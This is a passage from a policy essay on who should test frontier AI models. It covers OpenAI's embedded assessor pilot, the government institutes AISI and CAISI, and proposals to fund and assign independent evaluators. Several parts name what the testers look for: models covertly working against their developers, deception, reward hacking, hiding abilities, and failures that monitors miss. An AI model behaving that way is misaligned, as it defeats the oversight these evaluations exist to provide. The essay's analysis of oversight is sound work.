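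Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could weaken outside evaluation, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organizations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors narrower access. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

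### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on November 16. Apollo and METR are established evaluators, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of the projects, as quoted by Mowshowitz, with Transluce's account of its terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
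|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, behavior they flagged, and conversations with researchers |
| Goodfire | Problems during training runs | Models' internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
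| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

This is much more access than an ordinary API offers. At the start of 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model, but Goodfire's researchers will now analyze the internals of OpenAI's models. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second study, on how well OpenAI's monitors work.

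But the access is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's September pledge.

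Limits on talking to staff may matter as much as limits on access to models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

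OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. An approved list gives employees the clear rules that the dismissed researchers wanted, but it also makes it hard for a worried employee to approach an assessor without the company finding out.

The dispute has continued since the pilot began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considers its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

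### What the assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The Forum's signatories would have allowed redactions only for a short list of reasons. Transluce's terms let OpenAI request far more, since nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can test them, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. But the restriction removes much of the public benefit of embedding evaluators in a lab, because the main reason to do so is to learn about models before release.

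Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewards and one on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect a problem. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumors, but it also means that an employee's warning may never become public if Apollo cannot access the documents that would support it.

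Both organizations are allowed to explain how these limits affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These terms are better than METR's in June, when OpenAI had to approve METR's account of its test. If readers know that OpenAI withheld certain records, they can at least put less trust in the conclusions.

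Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The work is useful but closer to consulting than to an audit.

### Who pays

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It also supplies Apollo's team with computing and tools. The computing would help a university team, which might otherwise need a grant for it, but the team would still have to pay its own people to work on site for weeks or months. A project the size of Apollo's, with six people working for four months, would cost the equivalent of two years of one person's salary.

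The Forum's condition on other commercial business may be harder to meet. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the idea because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. That suggests some independence, but a company that has discussed a sale with the lab it assesses should disclose the talks prominently.

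People also move between labs and evaluators. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at AISI. Such moves are hard to avoid while few people have the necessary skills. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are sensible ways to manage the problem.

### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can work inside a lab for months and still not establish whether its models are safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Evaluators need access that lets them test a particular claim and find out whether it is false.

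Suppose, with invented numbers, that Apollo wants to check whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and that such attempts appear in one of every 100,000 transcripts. If Apollo reads 10,000 transcripts chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). It would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding none in 10,000 transcripts would show only that attempts probably appear in fewer than one of every 3,300.

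This calculation assumes that the transcripts are a random sample and that Apollo recognizes every attempt it sees. If OpenAI picks the transcripts, even honestly, the result is weak evidence about the rest. If Apollo mostly sees behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged, it can check whether those flags were correct, but not how often the monitors missed something. To measure the misses, an evaluator could plant known examples of bad behavior and count how many the monitors catch, or search unflagged transcripts with its own tools. Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools and tests, which it needs because nobody can read 300,000 transcripts by hand.

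A good agreement would settle what evaluators can access, how they choose their samples, and which results would count against the company's claim before anyone knows the findings. Without such a plan, employee-level access could produce a long report with no clear conclusion. A narrower project can produce good evidence about a narrow claim, provided the evaluators don't present it as a judgment of the whole company.

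### How good an alternative this is

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that they can see things they couldn't see from a public facility. A university team with an enclave, a supercomputer and full access to a model's weights still couldn't tell whether a company's monitors cover all internal uses, or what managers do when an alarm goes off. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. This seems right, so better public infrastructure would not remove the need for evaluators inside the labs.

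Outside evaluators have already informed the public. NPR reports that an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development raised concern about how close labs are to automating their own research. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. Outside evaluation also benefits the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

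The route is also fast. Altman made his promise on September 12, and OpenAI announced the four agreements 65 days later. By comparison, NAIRR took more than two years to go from a task force to a pilot. The labs already have the computers, the models and the security staff, so nobody has to create a new institution or protect another copy of the weights.

The company under test makes nearly every important choice. OpenAI picked the four organizations and the training run that METR will study, and it must approve each member of Transluce's team. Screening for security is reasonable, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a harsh critic, and outsiders might never know. Having someone other than the lab assign the evaluators would address this. The lab can also decide not to repeat the exercise. Transluce expects broader access for a follow-up in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't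 settled the details.

Even government testers can run into these limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks, but the public couldn't verify this.

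Academics get the least from this arrangement. None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university, and all four projects concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not the biology team's question about dangerous knowledge. A lab can supervise only a limited number of outsiders with access to its most sensitive systems, so even a generous program would have few places, and many of the professors who signed the Forum's letter would probably never get one. The signatories also asked labs to offer independent researchers broader forms of access, and described embedding as a complement to these. For the biology team, a helpful-only model behind a controlled interface would be more useful than being embedded at OpenAI, and a lab could offer it to many more people.

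## Government institutes as central testers

Labs rarely let universities test unreleased models, but they let a few governments do so. A country could build on this by making one public institute its main outside tester. Britain's AISI and the US center CAISI come closest to that role. Both depend on the labs' consent. In September 2026, it became clear that AISI also depended on the consent of the White House.

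### How AISI chooses and runs its tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't test every model. In its first year it chose those that seemed likely to match or beat the best available, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. AISI acknowledged that this approach could miss other dangerous models. It tested whether models could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, harm society through means such as manipulation, or act as agents that might escape human oversight. It also checked for weak safeguards.

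Labs often leave little time for testing before a release, so AISI designed three tiers of tests. Tier 1 is automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the automated tests show a worrying jump in ability, AISI moves to Tier 2. Its staff then tune prompts by hand, invent new attacks and examine individual successes and failures, which takes another week or two. Tier 3 adds full expert red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

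This saves effort, but it works only if the Tier 1 tests catch every model that needs a closer look. If they miss a danger, nobody runs the later tests that might find it. AISI called it an open question how well results from one tier predict results in the next.

AISI compares each score with a baseline, such as the scores of human experts, novices or earlier models. It also wants to decide in advance which scores would count as dangerous, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the result. In its first year, it published results for four models from major companies.

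### CAISI's agreements and budget

CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes them as renegotiated versions of earlier voluntary agreements. CAISI can test the companies' models before release, in classified settings, and can study versions with reduced or no safeguards.

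The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements and wants the federal government to lead this kind of testing. Its members have reason to prefer a single tester that needs a company's consent.

CAISI is small for this job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and $130 million a year, or roughly $186,000 per person. At that rate, CAISI's budget would cover about 54 people, including their computers and offices.

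CAISI also struggles to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a think tank proposal for the Commerce Department, says AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most federal salaries. Senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. NIST's head now runs the center as acting director.

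Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### NIST's blind data

NIST introduced a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the program.

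NIST has long tested face recognition software. Companies submit their programs, NIST runs them on images the companies haven't seen, and it publishes how accurate each program was. This is a good model for a public tester because it keeps the test material secret while making the results public. But NIST can run those programs itself. Testing a closed model through its developer's API means sending the developer the questions, so they might not stay secret for a second test.

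### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump brought the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, into model testing. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' advanced hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

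The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

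The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, but labs may not feel free to refuse. Later in June, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government then restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described control over access to new models as shifting from the labs to the government.

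### The case for a central tester

Governments know things about attackers that universities don't. Suppose an intelligence service learned that a terrorist group had failed at one step in growing a pathogen. A government tester could test whether a new model would have solved that problem. A university biology team wouldn't know to test for this, and the government couldn't safely tell it. AISI says detailed work on how an attack might unfold often requires highly sensitive information about methods and attackers.

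Governments also have classified laboratories, cleared staff and security agencies that can help when something goes wrong. Sharing these among many tests spreads the cost, although a central facility is a more attractive target. Models aren't necessarily safer at AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said that these companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

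A government institute's biggest advantage may be bargaining power. Governments buy AI products, control exports and can pass laws, so labs have good reason to cooperate with them. A university has almost nothing to offer a lab or threaten it with. This helps explain why CAISI gets models without safeguards and the biology team doesn't. Even with this advantage, AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

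A central tester can reuse a test across labs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good test costs $400,000 to build and $20,000 to run on each model. One institute could test one model from each of five labs for $500,000 ($400,000 + 5 × $20,000). If five teams each built their own test for one model, they would spend $2.1 million in total (5 × $420,000), and nobody could compare their results directly.

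Other industries offer some support for this approach. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites a review of nine auditing systems. Public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and the information was sensitive. According to the review, however, too much public involvement could make auditing less efficient.

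### The dispute of September 2026

AISI had usually tested leading models before release, but in September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and didn't give it to AISI. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. On September 22 Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

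Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

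Accounts differ on whether the White House asked or ordered the companies to stop sharing models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it "ordered" them to, but Politico's account of a request is better sourced. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had taken two models offline on the government's instructions three months earlier.

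AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, but whether it had early access to the three models launched on September 22 is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI wouldn't be able to test them, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company confirmed this, and AISI could presumably still test the public versions as a customer.

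The White House had a reasonable motive. A model that is very good at finding security flaws could endanger US systems, and the official said the government wanted to secure them before partners got the model. But Britain's AISI has experience testing such models and might have helped find the flaws sooner. If CAISI carried out the American review, the policy also put it ahead of AISI, which has eight times its budget.

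On October 11, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and developers could again give AISI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the change restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House and the two companies didn't immediately comment. It is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1, or whether American testers still go first.

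### When one government can close the gate

A short delay can severely limit pre-release testing. If a lab finishes a model six weeks before its planned release and the US government takes its full 30 days, AISI has 12 days left. That is enough for Tier 1 and perhaps Tier 2, but not for Tier 3, which AISI reserves for the most worrying models.

Having several institutes is the usual way to prevent a single government from stopping all testing, but it works poorly when the labs are in one country. Institutes in Britain, Singapore and Canada all need access to American models, and the White House could ask labs to withhold a model from all of them. The EU's AI Office is better protected because it has a legal right to request access, though a lab might then face conflicting demands from the EU and the US government.

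A mix of government, nonprofit and university testers would be harder to shut out than several government institutes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month OpenAI limited the model to government-approved customers. But the White House could pressure a lab to exclude METR too.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner under the executive order. The proposal mainly concerns companies that run critical infrastructure, but if the criteria also covered evaluators, AISI or a university could show that it qualified, and the government would have to explain a refusal. A president could still ignore the criteria, but publishing them would make an arbitrary decision easier to see.

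### Secret results

CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. CAISI had earlier published an evaluation of DeepSeek that found the Chinese company's model worse than others on accuracy, security and cost. Bad news about a Chinese competitor is politically easy to publish, but the public needs the same information about American models, which far more Americans use.

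ABC News contrasts this with car safety. Government researchers crash cars into walls, analyze what happens to the dummies, and publish the data. Manufacturers know that buyers can and will compare the results, so they have more reason to fix a problem than a lab whose test results stay secret.

The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill which Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced, would put CAISI into law but could make its work more secret. A company could decide which of the information it gave CAISI was confidential, and the public couldn't get that information through a freedom of information request. CAISI could publish combined results that didn't identify anyone, but those would be of little use when only a handful of labs build frontier models. For example, readers might learn that one of five models gave dangerous help, but not which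 one.

Questions built on classified intelligence have to stay secret. But an institute could publish, without revealing them, the model's name and version, the dates of the test, how much access the institute had to the model, the kinds of tests it ran, what it didn't test, and its overall conclusion. The executive order allows agencies to share the NSA's assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government could start sharing this information without a new law.

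Someone outside the NSA also needs to check the classified work. The same official sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so a mistake in the benchmark could go unnoticed. In its October proposal, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

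This would probably catch technical errors, but the centers would be less independent of government than of industry. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department.

### Capture and the National AI Laboratory

An institute can become too close to the companies it tests or to the politicians who fund it. CAISI faces both risks. Its agreements are voluntary, so a lab that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

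Those benefits could be real, but they don't answer the concern about independence. An institute that gains influence by pleasing the White House has more to lose by publishing unwelcome findings. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A stronger tester would be good for the public, but OpenAI might also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding, as Roll Call reported. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center. But Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and CAISI would remain part of an executive department.

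The Federation of American Scientists proposes going further by creating a National AI Laboratory. The Commerce Department would sponsor it, but an outside organization would run it, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service and let researchers publish. It would test models regularly, study how to measure them, and respond quickly to new dangers. CAISI would oversee the laboratory and coordinate standards.

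A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISI's current budget. A full laboratory could be as large as the Software Engineering Institute. It would need millions of dollars of computing each year, but it wouldn't need to train frontier models, the most expensive part of AI research.

The proposal is probably the best available way for the US government to hire good evaluators. It is less convincing as protection against political pressure, because the Commerce Department would still set the laboratory's goals and request its money. The laboratory would also have to support American AI exports, and a body that helps sell American models shouldn't decide whether they are safe. The laboratory would be more credible if Congress assigned export promotion to another body, set a fixed term for the laboratory's director, and required it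 to publish on a schedule.

Arm's-length status has also caused problems. The Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and critics then complained of micromanagement. Other laboratories have drifted beyond their original missions. A panel of experts cited by the Federation thought sponsors should set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. That division seems sensible for model testing too.

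Another difficulty is that recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. Labs may release several generations of models before a new center is ready, so Congress would have to strengthen CAISI in the meantime.

### One set of priorities

A central tester also decides which dangers to look for. The executive order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might never qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it for biological risks under its own agreements. But if only models that qualified under the NSA's benchmark got serious attention, those risks would go untested.

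Using several testers reduces the risk of missing a danger only if they work differently. Suppose three testers each have a 20% chance of missing a certain danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all copy one government test, the chance is close to 20%. Governments should therefore share methods but also pay some teams to develop their own tests independently.

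Public priorities can be too narrow in other ways. An administration may not want to know whether models spread propaganda that favors it, or whether a government agency is using a model dangerously. Universities are better placed to study these questions, particularly if their funding doesn't come from that administration. A government could also only assign independent evaluators and let them choose more of the tests.

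### What happens to outside researchers

Labs have limited staff to support outside tests. Once a government institute has tested a model, a lab can more easily tell a university that another test is unnecessary. Institutes also compete with universities for the same few experts. Thurnherr and colleagues note that government institutes that develop tests entirely by themselves do little to help other evaluators grow.

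An institute can also help outsiders evaluate models, as AISI did by releasing Inspect for free. CAISI has worked with Scale AI, a private data company, which published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, in October 2026. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Partnerships like this spread the work beyond government, but an institute that works only with companies won't do much for academics.

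The Senate bill is more promising. It would create a testing program that brings together NIST, the national laboratories, NAIRR, companies and other groups, partly to encourage independent evaluators. The program would have to look for ways to reduce the computing that tests require and, where practical, develop versions that need little computing, which would directly help small teams. But the bill gives CAISI no new enforcement power and relies on information that is public or that companies choose to provide, so it wouldn't give outsiders access to closed models.

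### Dividing the work

Governments and academics don't need to compete for every test. Thurnherr and colleagues set out nine criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation, including the expertise it requires, how sensitive the information is, how urgently it is needed, whether its developer has good incentives, how much access to the model it needs, and what it costs. They also compare four arrangements, in which a government institute writes the test itself, writes it with contractors, funds others to write it, or leaves it to the AI company.

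The memo is about who writes tests, but the same criteria help to decide who should run them. Applied to several examples, they suggest this division:

| Test | Who should write it | Who should run it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with steps that intelligence services know attackers find difficult | Government | Government | Classified information |
| Attacks on a copy of a power grid's control system | Government with hired specialists | Government | Sensitive details, rare skills and high cost |
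| Troubleshooting failed biology procedures | Academics with public grants | Government or another tester with an unfiltered model | Scientific expertise, and little need for classified data |
| New ways to detect a model that hides its abilities | Academics and nonprofits | Academics on open-weight models, then trusted testers on closed ones | Freedom to experiment |
| Political bias in public chatbots | Academics | Academics with ordinary accounts | Independence from government |
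| Tests that need constant adjustment to one unreleased model | The lab, with outside evaluators | Both | Deep access, with a check on the lab's conflict of interest |

Much of the work on biological risks can stay outside government. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, because many useful tests cover harmless skills such as advising on laboratory methods. The biology team's questions about failed procedures test this kind of skill.

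The team could therefore use a public grant to write its 100 questions and give them to AISI, which would run them on a version of the model without safeguards. The lab wouldn't have to give another outside group access, and the team wouldn't need to build a secure facility. AISI would get questions from biologists it didn't have to hire. Other university teams could contribute tests in the same way, so AISI's staff wouldn't have to devise every test themselves.

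This would work only if AISI gave the team enough information about the results. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the line between writing, running and interpreting a test is often blurry. AISI would need to know how the biologists chose their questions and grading rules, and the biologists would need to read the model's answers to tell a lack of knowledge from a badly worded question. If AISI's agreement with the lab allowed it to return only a total score, the team couldn't improve the test or defend the result. Future agreements should let institutes run outsiders' tests and share the transcripts with vetted test authors, and should let those authors publish the scores whether or not the lab likes them.

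## Who pays and assigns independent evaluators

The biology team could ask AISI to run its questions, but AISI can't test every model, and many outside evaluators are private organizations. The developer usually chooses which evaluator tests its model and often covers some of the cost. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that a new federal clearinghouse assign and pay evaluators instead. The alternatives are a fund that the industry pays into, a market of licensed private firms, and government grants.

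### When the developer picks and pays

An evaluator hired by a developer wants the next contract and knows that the developer can hire someone else. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give an example of this conflict of interest from accounting. Arthur Andersen audited Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also cites studies of financial auditing that find a bias toward management even when nobody commits fraud.

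A developer can also get a misleading result from honest evaluators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a model's dangerous ability. If someone else assigns one evaluator, the chance of a clean report is 20%. If the developer privately hires all five and publishes only a clean report, the chance of having one to publish is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could bias the result for less money by asking evaluators about their methods in advance and hiring the least strict one.

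Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that an evaluator can agree to a narrow test, and that customers may then mistake a favorable report for approval of the whole system. An evaluator may also have helped design the safeguards it is assessing. Both problems are real, although Desai's own company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 leaves open who pays and assigns independent evaluators. Six AI companies signed the voluntary accord, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Desai notes that it calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Careful auditors can lose out under such loose terms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary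 by a professional auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

An evaluator that refuses fees can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no funding from frontier labs, but its investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This doesn't show that METR was lenient, but OpenAI could have made the investigation much harder to afford by withholding the credits.

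Personal ties are another difficulty. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies respond to such complaints by saying that the research community has always been small. That's true, and it's a good reason for someone other than the lab or the evaluator to judge which ties are acceptable.

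### One audit through the clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would oversee private auditing firms, accredit them and assign their work. If a lab wanted an audit of a new model's biological risks, the process would look roughly like this:

1. The lab opts in and pays a fee into the system. It doesn't hire an evaluator itself.
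2. The clearinghouse accredits evaluators who meet minimum standards. The fees support this group of evaluators, including new entrants.
3. The clearinghouse assigns one of them to the lab, avoiding conflicts of interest.
4. The lab provides access to the model, and the evaluator tests it.
5. The evaluator reports the result.

The fee should be the same whatever the evaluator finds. A lottery to assign qualified evaluators would be hard to manipulate if the pool were large enough. If only two accredited groups understood pathogens, the lab could guess that it would get one of them and try to win favor with both.

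The fourth step could give small teams access they can't get alone. The clearinghouse could make adequate access a condition of joining, for example at least 20 business days with a version of the model without safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a summary or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The evaluator should also send its report to the clearinghouse and the company at the same time, so that the company can't quietly suppress an unfavorable one.

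### What the proposal borrows

The Federation compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose makers can't simply declare their own products safe. It borrows the structure of financial auditing, in which private firms do the audits, an independent board accredits the firms, and the government oversees the board. In the United States, that board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron collapsed.

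Neutral assignment would make the clearinghouse stricter than these precedents, since American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors and toy makers choose among approved laboratories. But the clearinghouse would be weaker in that an AI developer could decline to join, whereas public companies must have an audit and toy makers must have their products tested.

Two Supreme Court decisions make the Federation doubt that a federal agency could do the testing itself. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. The Federation expects these rulings to leave agencies with weaker expertise and more exposed to partisan influence. It therefore wants Congress to have a federal body supervise private evaluators.

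This is a good argument for keeping the evaluators outside government, but the clearinghouse would also be a federal body. If the White House could replace its leaders, it could influence which evaluators the clearinghouse accredited or which one it sent to a favored company. Brundage and colleagues propose a slightly more independent body, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could revoke accreditation but would need the government's final approval for its standards. That leaves some room for political pressure, though officials would find it harder to interfere in a single audit.

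### A fund the industry pays into

Koivula and Tlaie propose keeping private funding but no longer letting each company choose its own assessor. Companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, would help set up this system.

Koivula and Tlaie cite a German inspection association as a precedent. After a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organizations that now inspect cars and medical devices in Germany. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a factory owner whose boiler exploded lost the factory, while much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on strangers. Koivula and Tlaie recognize that incentives are a problem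 and want stronger liability laws.

They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI:

contribution = 0.0005 × capital spending

A company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie say these amounts are in the same range as the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company. The formula would need adjusting for labs that rent their computers, because rent usually counts as an operating cost.

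A single lab would have little power over an assessor it didn't choose or pay. But the contributors could still weaken the fund together by cutting their payments or appointing a timid manager. Koivula and Tlaie propose protections that include involving civil society in running the fund, rotating assessors regularly, and creating a protected channel for reporting interference. A contract committing each company to pay for five years would help more, because the fund could then keep operating after a report the companies disliked.

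### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI assurance, wants a market in which evaluators compete for customers. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, it says businesses using AI need independent assurance but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Customers who can't tell a good evaluation from a poor one will tend to buy whichever is cheaper, so a license could help them.

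California has begun to build such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the first, SB 813. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these verifiers charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

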